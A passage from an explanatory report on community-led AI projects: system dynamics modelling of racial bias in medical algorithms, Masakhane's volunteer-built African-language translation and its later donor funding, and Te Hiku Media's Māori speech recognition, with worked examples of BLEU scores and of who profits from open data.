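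A group often starts with a causal loop diagram, in which arrows connect causes to effects. A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. In Martin and colleagues' example, borrowers who repay their loans improve their credit scores, which helps them get more loans to repay. This is a reinforcing loop, because it amplifies any change, good or bad. Borrowers who default damage their scores and get fewer loans, which leaves them fewer to default on. This is a balancing loop, because it counteracts the original change. Two short lines across an arrow mark a delay, such as the time repayments take to raise a score.

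The diagram does not give the size of these effects. To calculate them, the group distinguishes stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, from flows, which fill or drain them, like the water in a bathtub and its taps and drain. The level of a stock at time t is

S(t) = S₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (inflow − outflow) dt

The level at any time is the starting level plus everything that has flowed in, minus everything that has flowed out. If 100 people are waiting for a scan, and each month 30 more join the queue and the clinic scans 25, the queue reaches 130 after six months. Once each flow has a formula, a computer can simulate the system for years ahead, and the group can change one part and see what happens to the rest.

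Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented lender and two groups of borrowers, one with a 0.8 probability of repaying and the other with 0.6. Both groups start with an average credit score of 550. The lender can either accept borrowers with lower scores or give those borrowers longer to repay. Over 20 simulated years, both policies earned the lender almost the same profit. When the lender accepted lower scores, the gap in credit scores between the groups widened, much as it did with no change of policy. Longer repayment terms raised scores in both groups, especially the group less likely to repay. A lender who looked only at profits would have had no reason to prefer longer repayment terms.

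The choice of what to measure matters as much as the model's equations. Practitioners ask a group to graph the trend that worries it and the trend it wants to see, and they call this graph the reference mode. A lender might graph its profits, and borrowers their financial well-being.

### From accurate algorithms to treated patients

Google was the lead sponsor of the second Data for Black Lives conference, held at MIT in January 2019, and ran a workshop there on system dynamics and the racial wealth gap. Donald Martin Jr., the Google manager who led both papers, describes the preparations in *Exploring System Dynamics, inclusive ML and societal impact*, an interview with Jean-Baptiste (2019). Advice from community organisers helped persuade Google that people who shared the attendees' experiences should teach the workshop. So about 15 people, some of them Google staff, attended a "learning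 lab" in November 2018, then planned the workshop and taught it two months later.

Seventy people attended, and ten community facilitators led them in small groups. Afterwards, some participants and facilitators wanted to learn more by modelling a specific problem, and chose racial bias in medical algorithms. *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues, 2020) describes the four monthly 90-minute video calls that followed, between September 2019 and January 2020. Each call had two to six participants besides the three organisers. Eight people took part overall, and only one joined every call. The eight worked in fields such as public health, youth development, environmental justice and technology, and the organisers did not record their race. The organisers were a Black woman, a white woman and a white man, and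 one of them was an expert in racial health disparities.

The organisers took their first reference mode, how accurately an algorithm detects a disease, from the news media's framing of the issue. On the first call, participants replaced it with the share of people developing a condition who get effective treatment. Early versions of the model contained little besides an algorithm, its training data and the patients who supplied that data, and the group's main question about these versions was "Where are the people?"

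Participants also discussed how racial bias affects which illnesses get money for better treatment. The group modeled a general condition instead of a particular disease so they could consider how the same loops might vary between illnesses. This made the discussion broader but the model harder to check against real patients.

### Why better detection can widen the gap

An invented example shows why the new question matters. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups have the same disease, and a test detects 70% of cases among those who seek care in either group. In group A, 80% seek care, and 90% of those whose disease is detected start treatment. In group B, where people have less insurance and less trust in doctors, the figures are 50% and 60%. The number of people treated is then 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 504 in group A and 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 210 in group B.

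| Change | Treated in group A | Treated in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 504 | 210 | 294 |
| Detection rises to 90% in both groups | 648 | 270 | 378 |
| Care-seeking in group B rises to 80% | 504 | 336 | 168 |
| 90% of detected cases in group B start treatment | 504 | 315 | 189 |
| Both changes in group B | 504 | 504 | 0 |

The better test increases the number treated by 29% in both groups. But group A gains 144 treated patients and group B only 60, because fewer people in group B reach the test or start treatment after it. The test is equally accurate for both groups throughout, so checking its accuracy would reveal no racial gap. Raising care-seeking in group B helps its members more than the better test does, even with the old detection rate.

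This calculation treats each percentage as fixed, but people who see a relative recover may become more willing to visit a doctor, and people who see one die after a missed diagnosis may become less willing. The group wanted its model to include these effects.

### Trust and memory

When the organisers used a bathtub to explain stocks, the conversation quickly turned to historical trauma and how it accumulates. In response, the organisers gave the model two stocks of memory, one for successful treatments and one for deaths that people blame on poor medical care. Participants said from personal experience that bad events stay with people longer than good ones, so the organisers set the time to forget at five years for a good experience and ten years for a death.

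Trust in the model depends partly on the share of remembered experiences that are good. Suppose a community remembers 100 successful treatments and 100 deaths, and nothing new happens for five years. If people forget a fifth of the successes and a tenth of the deaths each year, they will end up remembering 33 successes and 59 deaths. The share of good memories falls from 50% to 36% even though care has not got worse.

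The simulated Black population starts with more remembered deaths and less trust than the white one. These starting values reflect abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. The group agreed that white Americans who know about Tuskegee do not consider it when deciding whether to trust their own doctors.

People who trust medical care more are more likely to go for screening, accept treatment and seek a second opinion if a test misses their disease. Successful treatment raises trust further, so each of these effects is part of a reinforcing loop. A balancing loop limits the gains because more screening also produces more missed cases, and some of those patients die, which reduces trust. A randomized trial cited by Obermeyer and colleagues provides some outside evidence for the first link. Black patients assigned to a Black doctor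 accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor, which could be due to greater trust or better communication.

### Testing three policies

The organisers simulated 20 years and introduced each policy at the start of year five. They first increased the screening rate by 15%, as an outreach campaign might. This raised the share of Black Americans who received treatment by only about 2%. Neither the algorithm nor access to treatment had improved, so the campaign also led to more missed cases and more deaths, and trust barely changed.

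The second policy was a marketing campaign about successful treatments, which the organisers represented by raising the time to forget a good experience from five years to eight. After 20 years it had raised treatment only slightly more than the screening campaign, but trust had grown much more and treatment was still rising. When they extended the simulation by another 20 years, 5% more Black Americans received treatment. The campaign makes people remember good care for longer without giving them better care. The organisers left the quality of treatment out of the model, so extra trust could hardly do harm in it, although real patients who distrust a bad hospital may be right.

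The simulation also showed how an algorithm can seem most accurate for the group it serves worst. Doctors discover a missed case only if the patient returns. In the invented example, the test detects 70% of the sick people screened, so it misses 240 of 800 in group A and 150 of 500 in group B. Suppose 80% of the missed patients in group A return, but only 20% in group B. Doctors will then learn of 192 missed cases in group A and 30 in group B. The test will appear to detect 74% of cases in group A and 92% in group B, although the true figure is 70% for both.

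This affected the third policy, which was to collect more training data until the algorithm seemed accurate enough. One version stopped collection when average accuracy across both groups appeared acceptable, and the other stopped it for each group separately. Separate targets helped less, although they sound fairer, because the algorithm appeared to work well for Black patients and data collection for them slowed too soon. Both versions increased the number of people treated, but the algorithm still worked better for white patients while appearing to work better for Black patients. This is the model's most useful finding because it does not depend on precise numbers. Any developer who learns about errors only from returning patients will underestimate them most in the groups least likely to return.

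None of the three policies expanded insurance or made treatment more available, although the organisers had set both lower for Black Americans in the model. In the invented example for group B, helping more diagnosed people start treatment did almost as much as persuading more people to seek care. The published tests show that more screening alone achieves little, but they cannot show how building trust compares with improving access to treatment.

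The model also omits false positives, in which a test finds a disease that the patient does not have. A participant had pointed out that false positives and missed cases may do different kinds of harm, and the organisers revised the model to track the missed cases. Omitting false positives makes screening look safer than it is. Coots and colleagues note that unnecessary follow-up after lung cancer screening can cause stress, pain and complications from biopsies. They also show that equal screening rates can hurt the people they are meant to protect. In the trial data they use, 74% of Black and 62% of white participants were at high enough risk for screening to be worthwhile. Screening only 62% of Black participants would leave out people who stood to benefit. The participants' measure, effective treatment among people who are ill, avoids this mistake.

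### How far to trust the numbers

The organisers used published data for some values, but many were estimates, including how fast people forget. They did not try to match a historical trend because the model did not describe a particular disease. The results therefore follow from the group's assumptions, and the 2% and 5% figures are not forecasts.

Kuhlberg and colleagues defend building the model this way because health records reflect the same bias they wanted to study, so a model that fits the records perfectly might reproduce it. This is a good reason to use what patients know, but their estimates may still be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the results depend on how they modelled trust. Martin and colleagues recommend testing a range of values when data are missing. The conclusion would be more convincing if, for instance, trust still mattered as much when the model assumed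 that people forget deaths as quickly as successes.

Another optimistic assumption in the model is that developers monitor an algorithm after release and improve it when it performs badly. Kuhlberg and colleagues think it more likely that developers meet a fixed standard once and then leave the algorithm in use until a better one replaces it.

### Who did the modelling

Community-based system dynamics is meant to teach participants to use the method themselves, but the calls provide little evidence that this happened. Participants discussed the model on the calls and on an online board, but the three organisers built it between calls, in sessions only they attended, and chose the stocks, equations and starting values. The organisers report that these sessions improved their modelling skills. One had known the method for less than a year, so the project may well have trained at least one new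 modeller.

Kuhlberg and colleagues do not report testing what the eight participants could do afterwards. Seven of the eight attended no more than three calls, and the paper appeared five months after the last call, too soon to tell whether they would use the method in their own work. At least two participants had also attended the learning lab in 2018, so some of their skills may have come from there.

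The learning lab is better evidence of capacity-building, because its attendees were teaching others within two months. They mainly taught how to draw diagrams, though, with some exposure to simulation. *Using societal context knowledge to foster the responsible application of AI* (Martin, 2023) describes community groups starting to draw causal loop diagrams within two hours. Turning a diagram into a working simulation takes much longer, and a community that can only draw the diagram still needs an expert to test its ideas.

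Participants influenced the model a great deal. They changed what it measured, led the organisers to treat missed cases separately, and supplied the idea that communities remember deaths. The organisers kept control of the model and offered its documentation on request, which makes this collaboration in Delgado and colleagues' terms. The paper thanks the participants by name but does not list them as co-authors. It does not mention paying them, though talking about deaths and mistreatment can be a heavy burden.

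### Google's interest in the model

Google had its own reasons for supporting this work. Martin told Jean-Baptiste that communities' descriptions and models of their problems could give product teams valuable "user need data". In 2023, Martin presented a diagram from the Data for Black Lives collaboration to explain the "data gap problem", the shortage of training samples from marginalised groups. In this account, building trust is the main way to increase screening, which produces the missing data.

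Participants had shifted the focus from data to treatment, but Google's account focused on data again. More data may well help these patients, as it did in the third policy test. But a company can obtain a more diverse dataset without many more people getting treatment. In the simulation, a 15% increase in screening had little effect on treatment or trust.

Martin and colleagues had anticipated part of this danger in 2020, when they warned that others could exploit a precise model of a marginalised group's vulnerabilities. They wanted communities to be partners instead of informants. Kuhlberg and colleagues do not describe any agreement giving participants a say in later uses of the model, or any hospital or developer that had committed to acting on it. Martin reported in 2023 that a classifier for toxic online comments used the team's broader approach to social context, but did not mention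 any diagnostic tool that changed because of the calls.

### Other uses of the method

Community groups have also used the method for problems that do not involve AI. *Applying Community-based System Dynamics to promote child health equity* (Greer, Nevels and colleagues, 2024) describes how a coalition working on children's health in Milwaukee used it. Coalition members co-wrote the paper, so they had a more formal role than the Data for Black Lives participants. In *Mapping the Dynamic Complexity of Sexual and Gender Minority Healthcare Disparities*, four community groups examined why people seek or avoid healthcare, a question close to the one about trust.

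Some groups do not need a simulation. *Structures and systems that promote nutrition security and climate adaptation* describes a project in Puerto Rico that produced a visual map of the causes of food and climate problems. A map can help people agree on what to investigate, and residents can question it without knowing calculus. But it cannot show which of two policies would have the larger effect, or reveal an unexpected finding such as the weaker results from separate data targets.

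Language models could reduce the need for experts. *SYMBIOSIS* (2025) presents a tool that lets people describe a problem in ordinary language and build a model with an AI assistant, without first learning the notation. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) tests how well language models extract causal loop diagrams from text and discuss errors in a system dynamics model. With a reliable assistant, the Data for Black Lives group could have changed the simulation during a call to try expanding insurance. Participants would still need enough training to spot a bad assumption, because the assistant might suggest a plausible cause that does not match anyone's experience.

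## Masakhane: African researchers build translation for their own languages

Masakhane is an online network of researchers and volunteers who build language technology for African languages. Its name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu. Masakhane's members chose the languages, trained the translation models and judged the results themselves, whereas university researchers trained the models in the Pittsburgh and feminicide projects. Parts of the network have since become an institution whose funders include companies that sell language models.

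### Why African languages were missing

In May 2020 the English Wikipedia had more than six million articles. The Yoruba edition had 32,572 for about 40 million speakers, and Luo, with 4.2 million speakers, had none. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes a cycle that most African languages never entered. Between English and French, plentiful text makes good translation software possible, people use it to translate more text, and the new text improves the software.

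Several things kept this cycle from starting elsewhere. Colonial governments imprisoned authors for writing novels in their own languages. Many people had no suitable keyboard. People who find nothing to read online in their language also have little reason to write in it. Existing translations were often narrow in scope. JW300, a collection covering many African languages, consists of texts created for missionary purposes.

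There were also few researchers to do the work. At the five main conferences on language technology in 2018, only five of the 2,695 institutional affiliations were African. Outsiders who can't read Igbo can download a collection of Igbo sentences, but they won't notice if half the translations are misaligned or the spelling mixes dialects.

Text in African languages is still scarce. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, found that African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web pages used to train language models. Across 14 African languages, OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to perform better in those with more text in the collection, though 14 languages are too few to measure the relationship precisely.

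### Open entry

Masakhane began with people who met at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning school, and then recruited through universities, Twitter, workshops and the press. It set no entry requirements, because few people in sub-Saharan Africa have been to university. Members could write, collect, translate or check text, or train or evaluate models, and could switch between these jobs at any time.

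The network met on weekly video calls and talked on Slack between them. Members voted on the agendas, and the notes were public, so anyone who missed a month could catch up. Experienced researchers from abroad mentored newcomers in machine learning and learned about African languages in return.

Newcomers also needed computers, so Masakhane gave them a tutorial notebook, a web page that combines instructions with code and runs the code on Google's machines. The notebook trained a translation model using JoeyNMT, a toolkit designed for beginners. The model learns from existing human translations to read an English sentence and predict its translation word by word.

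By 2020 the network had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. They published 46 benchmarks, each consisting of a trained model and its score on a test set that others could use for comparison. The benchmarks covered translation from English into 39 African languages, from French into two more, and from three languages into English. Thirty-three participants contributed them, each choosing the languages that mattered to them. An earlier survey had classed sixteen of the target languages as "left behind", meaning they had almost no digital resources.

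### From speaker to model builder

Nekoto and colleagues illustrate how a participant's role could change, using the example of someone who joins because she wants to translate educational material into her own language. Suppose the language is Luo. She opens the notebook, loads the Luo sentences from JW300 and trains a model, asking a mentor for help when the code fails. She then submits the model and its score to the network's public code repository under her own name. When she tries the model on a biology lesson and finds that it translates religious terms better than biological ones, she can tell the network's translators which texts to work on next.

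A translator at South Africa's parliament met a model builder through Masakhane, and together they obtained parliamentary translations that were officially public but hard to extract from internal systems. A Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to record and translate phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. Nigerian members translated their own writing, including undergraduate theses and personal religious stories, into Yoruba and Igbo.

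The first author of the 2020 paper is "∀", the mathematical symbol meaning "for all", which stands for the whole community. The other authors are dozens of named participants from universities, companies and the South African parliament. More than ten participants also published their own workshop papers.

This is much better evidence of capacity-building than the Data for Black Lives calls, because people without research training produced working models. But the 33 contributors were a small share of the 400 participants, and nobody tested what the others had learned. Most of the 37 members who answered a voluntary survey in early 2020 were undergraduates, though not necessarily in computer science. Masakhane also depended on outsiders, since most of its data came from missionary texts and its computing from Google.

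### What a BLEU score measures

The benchmarks report BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 that compares a machine's output with a human translation, called the reference. It counts how many of the output's words, and sequences of two, three and four words, also appear in the reference:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on. B penalizes short outputs so that a program can't score well by translating only the easy words. It equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the output.

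The table scores two possible outputs of the same length against the reference "the clinic is closed on friday but opens again on monday". In practice, software pools the matches from a whole test set before applying the formula, but the same weaknesses remain.

| Output | One word | Two words | Three words | Four words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the clinic is open on friday but opens again on monday | 10/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 4/8 | 70 |
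| the clinic will be shut friday and will reopen on monday | 5/11 | 2/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 0 |

A patient who read the output that scores 70 would turn up on the wrong day. The one that scores 0 is correct.

BLEU scores are also hard to compare across languages. IsiZulu often packs into one word what English spreads over several, so a single wrong prefix can make the whole word count as wrong. Masakhane's isiZulu model scored 4.87 on the JW300 test and its Lingala model scored 48.64, but that does not make the Lingala model ten times better. The chrF score compares sequences of letters, so it gives partial credit for nearly correct words.

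Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSA-COMET*, measured how closely such scores agree with people. Bilingual speakers rated translations from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated how well each automatic score's ranking of the translations matched the speakers' ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Averaged over ten language pairs, BLEU reached 0.374, a version of chrF reached 0.486, and the researchers' own score reached 0.626. Their score comes from a model trained on African speakers' ratings, so it can treat "shut" and "closed" as meaning the same thing. It did much worse, at 0.327, on Emakhuwa, a Mozambican language missing from the text used to train the underlying model.

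Human ratings can also be unreliable. The two people who rated isiZulu translations agreed so little (an agreement score of 0.107) that the researchers left the language out of the test.

### What the speakers found

Masakhane used human corrections as well as BLEU to evaluate its translations. In ten days, 11 volunteers corrected 707 machine translations in nine languages, often with help from family and friends. The texts were a COVID-19 survey and some TED talks. The researchers then scored the machine's original output against the corrected versions. The score was close to 0 if a volunteer had to rewrite nearly everything.

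| Language | Training sentences | BLEU on the standard test | BLEU against corrections: COVID-19 survey | BLEU against corrections: TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 | – |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.3 | – | 7.9 |
| Hausa (first evaluator) | 333,845 | 41.1 | 27.0 | 20.4 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
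| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 | – |
| Kiswahili | 875,558 | 48.9 | – | 60.5 |

The standard test for every language came from JW300, which was also the training data for every model except the Hausa one, which was trained on a mixture of sources. People correcting a machine's translation usually keep some of its wording, so scores against the corrected text should be higher than the standard scores, but they were lower for six of the nine languages. The Dendi model had a passable score of 22.3 on religious text but was useless for a health survey, and a researcher who did not speak Dendi could not have known this from the score.

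Igbo and Yoruba had almost the same amount of training data but very different results. Nekoto and colleagues attribute this to Igbo's many dialects, which the model mixed and the evaluator had to reduce to one. The evaluators also had to work out how to type Igbo's accents without a suitable keyboard, and whether to borrow English words such as "data". The Yoruba score of 85.9 may be partly luck, because it is based on 39 sentences and, with 11 volunteers for nine languages, one lenient editor could raise a score substantially. Two people who corrected the same Hausa translations agreed only moderately about which were worst.

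### From volunteers to a funded institution

Recording thousands of hours of speech is much harder for volunteers than correcting 707 sentences. The network now has a formal organisation, the Masakhane Research Foundation, which anchors the Masakhane African Languages Hub. The Hub makes grants and employs staff to manage them, including a finance officer who ensures compliance with donors' requirements. It aims to "empower one billion Africans by 2029". Kathleen Siminyu, who co-wrote the 2020 paper during the volunteer years, chairs the foundation's board.

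The Hub's first call for proposals, in 2025, attracted 93 applicants from 22 countries and led to four grants, according to The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap*. A larger call for data in 50 languages followed in January 2026. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* lists its backers as Google.org (Google's philanthropic arm), the Gates Foundation, and the British and Canadian governments' development funders. The call had three themes: speech recordings in 18 languages, tests of AI in everyday African settings, and combined image, text and speech data in 40 languages.

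In May 2026 the Hub, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, the Gates Foundation and Google.org launched LINGUA Africa. It offered grants of $50,000 to $250,000 and up to $400,000 in credits for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026). More than 800 applications came from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa, and 26 won, Brittle Paper (2026) reported.

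The 26 winners of Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* include Arusha Technical College, which is building a dataset for Tanzanian Sign Language, and the Nigerian group HausaNLP, which is adapting speech models to four Hausa dialects. Others plan a Kinyarwanda tutor for community health workers and legal help in Chichewa for women and girls in Malawi. Five of the winners are listed outside Africa: three in the United States, one in France and one in the United Arab Emirates.

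### Who sets the priorities now

In 2020, a Dendi speaker could train a Dendi model with the notebook. She still can, but a project that needs recordings, salaries and a lot of computing power has to win a grant, and about 97% of LINGUA Africa's applicants did not get one. The people who choose the winners therefore have great influence over which languages and uses are developed next.

The partners describe their roles in LINGUA Africa differently. Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement Successful Applicants* describes the initiative as "led by" the Hub. Microsoft presents it as a joint launch by four organisations and thanks the other three for their "close collaboration and support" in evaluation and selection. This wording suggests the funders helped choose the winners, but neither announcement says who made the final decision.

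Ten of the 26 project titles mention health or medicine, and several others concern farming. The Hub's plan names both sectors, along with education, climate and government services. Speakers may well want health information more than anything else, and the projects include very small languages such as Tjwao and Doma. However, most of these sectors are also familiar priorities of international donors, and a Damara speaker who wants to preserve songs would have a harder case to make than a clinic. Neither announcement describes a vote by speakers or by Masakhane's wider membership.

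Cloud credits give the companies another kind of influence. Some winners receive only computing credits, which they must spend with Microsoft or Google, and moving a project off one company's cloud may be expensive. The volunteers of 2020 also depended on Google, using its machines and a Google grant, but their calls had no fixed themes or selection panel.

Governments could fund this work instead of donors. Azime and colleagues recommend public grants for language technology, but they count only 12 of 54 African countries with a national AI policy, and most of their survey respondents saw little or no government support. Without public funding, the realistic alternative to donors may be a much smaller programme. In 2020, Masakhane came close to community ownership of the process and the models. LINGUA Africa looks more like a partnership, and how equal it is depends on selection rules that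 the partners have not published.

### Who profits from open data

Masakhane publishes its data and models so that anyone can build on them. Birhane and colleagues warn that a large technology company may make most of the money from this work and give nothing back to the people who did the translating. A student in Kampala can download the same sentences for free, but the company has the computers, engineers and customers to turn them into a product. Birhane and colleagues also fear that companies will become "the legitimate arbiters of African languages", in effect deciding which spelling or dialect counts as correct.

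They describe a risk but do not document a company that has done this, which would be hard because companies seldom disclose everything they train on. Some contributors to Common Voice, a Mozilla Foundation project that has collected speech from more than half a million volunteers, share the worry. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that after generative AI became popular, communities that had given data enthusiastically began asking who benefits from it. Some still favoured fully open licences, while others wanted more control or payment.

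The case for openness is that Masakhane's volunteers could not have started without other people's open data and free software. Speakers also gain when a company's product starts to work in their language, even if the company's shareholders gain more.

That argument depends on whether the products work. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, still performed much better in English than in African languages. Azime and colleagues report an average score of 81.0 in English and 67.0 across 14 African languages on seven tasks, including mathematics, reading comprehension and translation. In their tests, GPT-4o often replied in English or another wrong language when addressed in Fon, Tigrinya or Bambara. However, they attribute Yoruba's low translation scores to known errors in FLORES, a standard set of test sentences.

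Later results are better. In *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 2.4 points lower in African languages than in English, though the difference was 10 to 13 points on two other tests. In *NaijaS2ST* (2026), bilingual raters gave a Gemini-based system's spoken translations for Nigerian languages an average of more than 88 out of 100. A system built from openly available models scored between 65 and 77. Companies have released stronger models since, so the gap with English is probably smaller now for widely spoken African languages. The researchers have not tested most of the continent's more than 2,000 languages, including Dendi.

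A Masakhane-linked project shows more precisely who gains from shared data. For *AfriScience-MT* (Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2026), professional translators translated plain-language summaries of 230 scientific papers into six African languages and created new terms where none existed. The team had switched from whole papers to summaries because scientific texts took the translators up to ten times as long as ordinary ones. The table uses the score that Li and colleagues developed to compare systems before and after they were given example translations. NLLB and M2M100 are openly available models that the researchers trained further on the project's data. The two commercial models were given ten examples inside a more detailed prompt, so some of their improvement comes from the added detail.

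| System | Score without examples | Score with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.0 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| NLLB (1.3 billion parameters) | 65.9 | 67.3 |
| M2M100 (1.2 billion parameters) | 42.6 | 62.6 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that specialised data matters more than a model's size. The results support this up to a point, because a model small enough for a university to run came within one point of the best commercial one. But on whole documents the commercial models were further ahead, at 48.3 against 44.0 for the best open one. Meta's NLLB model also already scored 65.9 before training on the project's new translations, which added 1.4 points. Open data helps small African teams compete, as long as companies keep releasing models that those teams can adapt.

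### Licences and payment

Projects can pay people for their work at the outset. Li and colleagues paid about $590 for 3,300 ratings and $700 for translating 1,500 sentences, or roughly 18 cents a rating and 47 cents a sentence. The AfriScience-MT translators agreed on their pay after the team explained how it would use their work. Abdulmumin and colleagues acknowledge that this was a single payment with no continuing benefit, and that releasing the data openly risks commercial exploitation.

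The Mozilla Data Collective, launched by the Mozilla Foundation in November 2025, is a platform that lets dataset owners set conditions and a price. By May 2026, more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets in more than 300 languages, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2026). Owners can ask who wants the data and why before they approve a download. Paid listings opened on 30 July 2026. The owner keeps the whole licence fee, and the buyer pays Mozilla 5% on top of it.

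The fee goes to whoever uploads the data, and paid listings are open to verified organisations, according to Pangeanic (2026), a data company and early seller. If 1,000 people recorded their voices for that $10,000 dataset, an equal split would give them $10 each, but they would depend on the organisation to share the money. A community that controls the organisation can insist on a share, while one that only supplied the voices may find that a data broker profits from them instead of a technology company.

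Charging everyone would also shut out the students who built Masakhane's first models. Owners can avoid this by giving researchers free access and charging companies, but they then need staff to review requests and lawyers to deal with buyers who break the terms. Mozilla offers some technical help, including watermarks that can reveal where leaked data came from. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, chose to keep its recordings away from companies.

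These options work best for unreleased data. Li and colleagues published their ratings under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use, so anyone with a copy can keep using them whatever the raters later decide.

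## Te Hiku Media: a Māori broadcaster builds speech recognition

Te Hiku Media is a radio station and media organisation in Kaitāia, a poor rural town in the far north of New Zealand. It belongs to five iwi, or tribes: Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. It built software that transcribes te reo Māori, the Māori language, because it had decades of recordings and too few people who could write them down. Te Hiku keeps its recordings and sets conditions on the use of its tools, whereas Masakhane's volunteers let anyone use their data. Te Hiku chose the problem, runs the work and controls the data, which amounts to community ownership, although the government has provided most of the money.

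### A problem that came from the archive

From 1867, New Zealand law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and some teachers beat pupils for speaking te reo. The share of Māori who spoke it later fell from 90% to 12% within a generation, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). Te reo became an official language in 1987, and in 1990 the government began funding tribal radio stations, including Te Hiku.

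Te Hiku interviewed elders on one of its programmes, mainly so that listeners could hear how they spoke. Staff also recorded community meetings. In May 2013 elders and other native speakers met to decide what the station should do next. According to *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), the organisation's own history, they passed two resolutions that started the station's digital work and confirmed its purpose of passing on the language of the Far North. An online archive would help because 84% of the five tribes' members live elsewhere.

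The tribes gave permission to put the recordings online. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, and Keoni Mahelona, a Hawaiian engineer who leads its technology, did not want to use YouTube or Facebook, because uploading would give the companies rights over the material. Te Hiku built its own site instead and opened it in 2014.

Staff then started adding transcripts to interviews with elders so that learners could look up local expressions. The work was slow, and few people knew the language well enough to transcribe a speaker in her nineties. Mahelona, who had seen what voice assistants such as Siri could do, began looking into speech recognition as a way to finish the transcription.

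### Ten days of recordings

A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with the correct text. Te Hiku had little of this text, which was why it needed a recogniser. Many people who could not transcribe an elder's speech could still read a sentence aloud, so in 2018 Te Hiku wrote sentences covering all the sounds of the language and offered $5,000 to the community group that recorded the most. Dance troupes and canoe-racing teams took part.

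In ten days, about 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings totaling 310 hours, an average of about seven minutes per person. One teacher, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases, or about six hours at the average recording length. Komene said that people took part because Te Hiku promised to look after their recordings as a guardian and let them keep ownership. The $5,000 prize presumably helped too, but it would have been unlikely to attract that many recordings from people who distrusted Te Hiku.

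Te Hiku used the recordings to train DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser, with technical help from Dragonfly Data Science, a Wellington company. The first model was 86% accurate. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) describes how staff then used the model to produce rough transcripts of the archive. People who knew the language could correct these faster than they could transcribe from scratch, and the corrected transcripts could help train a better model.

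In 2019 the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment awarded Te Hiku NZ$13 million over seven years for Papa Reo, a project to build language tools for te reo Māori and then for other languages. Te Hiku was the only community-led organisation outside a university to receive money from this fund. The tools include Kaituhi, which transcribes recordings, and Rongo, a pronunciation app. Learners can use Rongo in private, "in the car or by the beach", according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch 'Rongo' To Support The Correct Pronunciation*. Te Hiku also made a synthetic voice, but by 2022 it had decided it was not good enough to release.

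The work has helped at least one smaller language. A researcher from the Cook Islands, whose language is related to Māori, started from Te Hiku's data and reached about 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of recordings. Other groups may find the example harder to follow. Te reo uses an alphabet similar to that of English and has many speakers for an Indigenous language. Makah, from the Pacific Northwest coast of North America, has about a dozen speakers and can express a whole English sentence in one word, so neither the ten-day campaign nor the usual software would transfer easily.

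The Papa Reo grant was due to run until about 2026. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) also gave Te Hiku a grant in 2023 for a bilingual platform on climate knowledge. Te Hiku would still own its tools if the grants ended, but it would need other money to pay its engineers.

### Who does the work

In 2024, nine of the 11 people on the data science project were Indigenous, according to *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024). Two or three were language specialists, and three or four were data scientists and engineers. One specialist transcribes each recording, and a senior specialist checks the transcript. When the sound is unclear, the two discuss what the speaker probably said, based on their knowledge of the language and the topic.

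Outside engineers have to learn how Te Hiku treats data. They must ask before trying anything new with the recordings, and Jones says Te Hiku has let some data scientists go because they "just want access to our data". Te Pūnaha Matatini (2022), a New Zealand research centre, reports that an intern named Dion spent the summer of 2021–22 making the recogniser more robust and was also introduced to data sovereignty. The centre and Te Hiku had already paid for several student internships in 2016–17, and work from these led to the speech recognition project. One of those students, Jamie Chow, stayed on part-time.

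The language specialists learn about modelling in return. After each test, the engineers study the error figures and the specialists read the transcripts, then everyone meets to decide what went wrong. Leoni and colleagues say this helps each person see how their work affects the rest. They write from inside the organisation and report no measure of what anyone learned, but one failed release shows why the team needs knowledge of both the language and modelling.

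### A better score and a worse transcript

Engineers usually judge a recogniser by its word error rate. They compare its transcript with a correct one, called the reference, and count the words it replaced with others (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) or added (insertions, I). If the reference has N words, then

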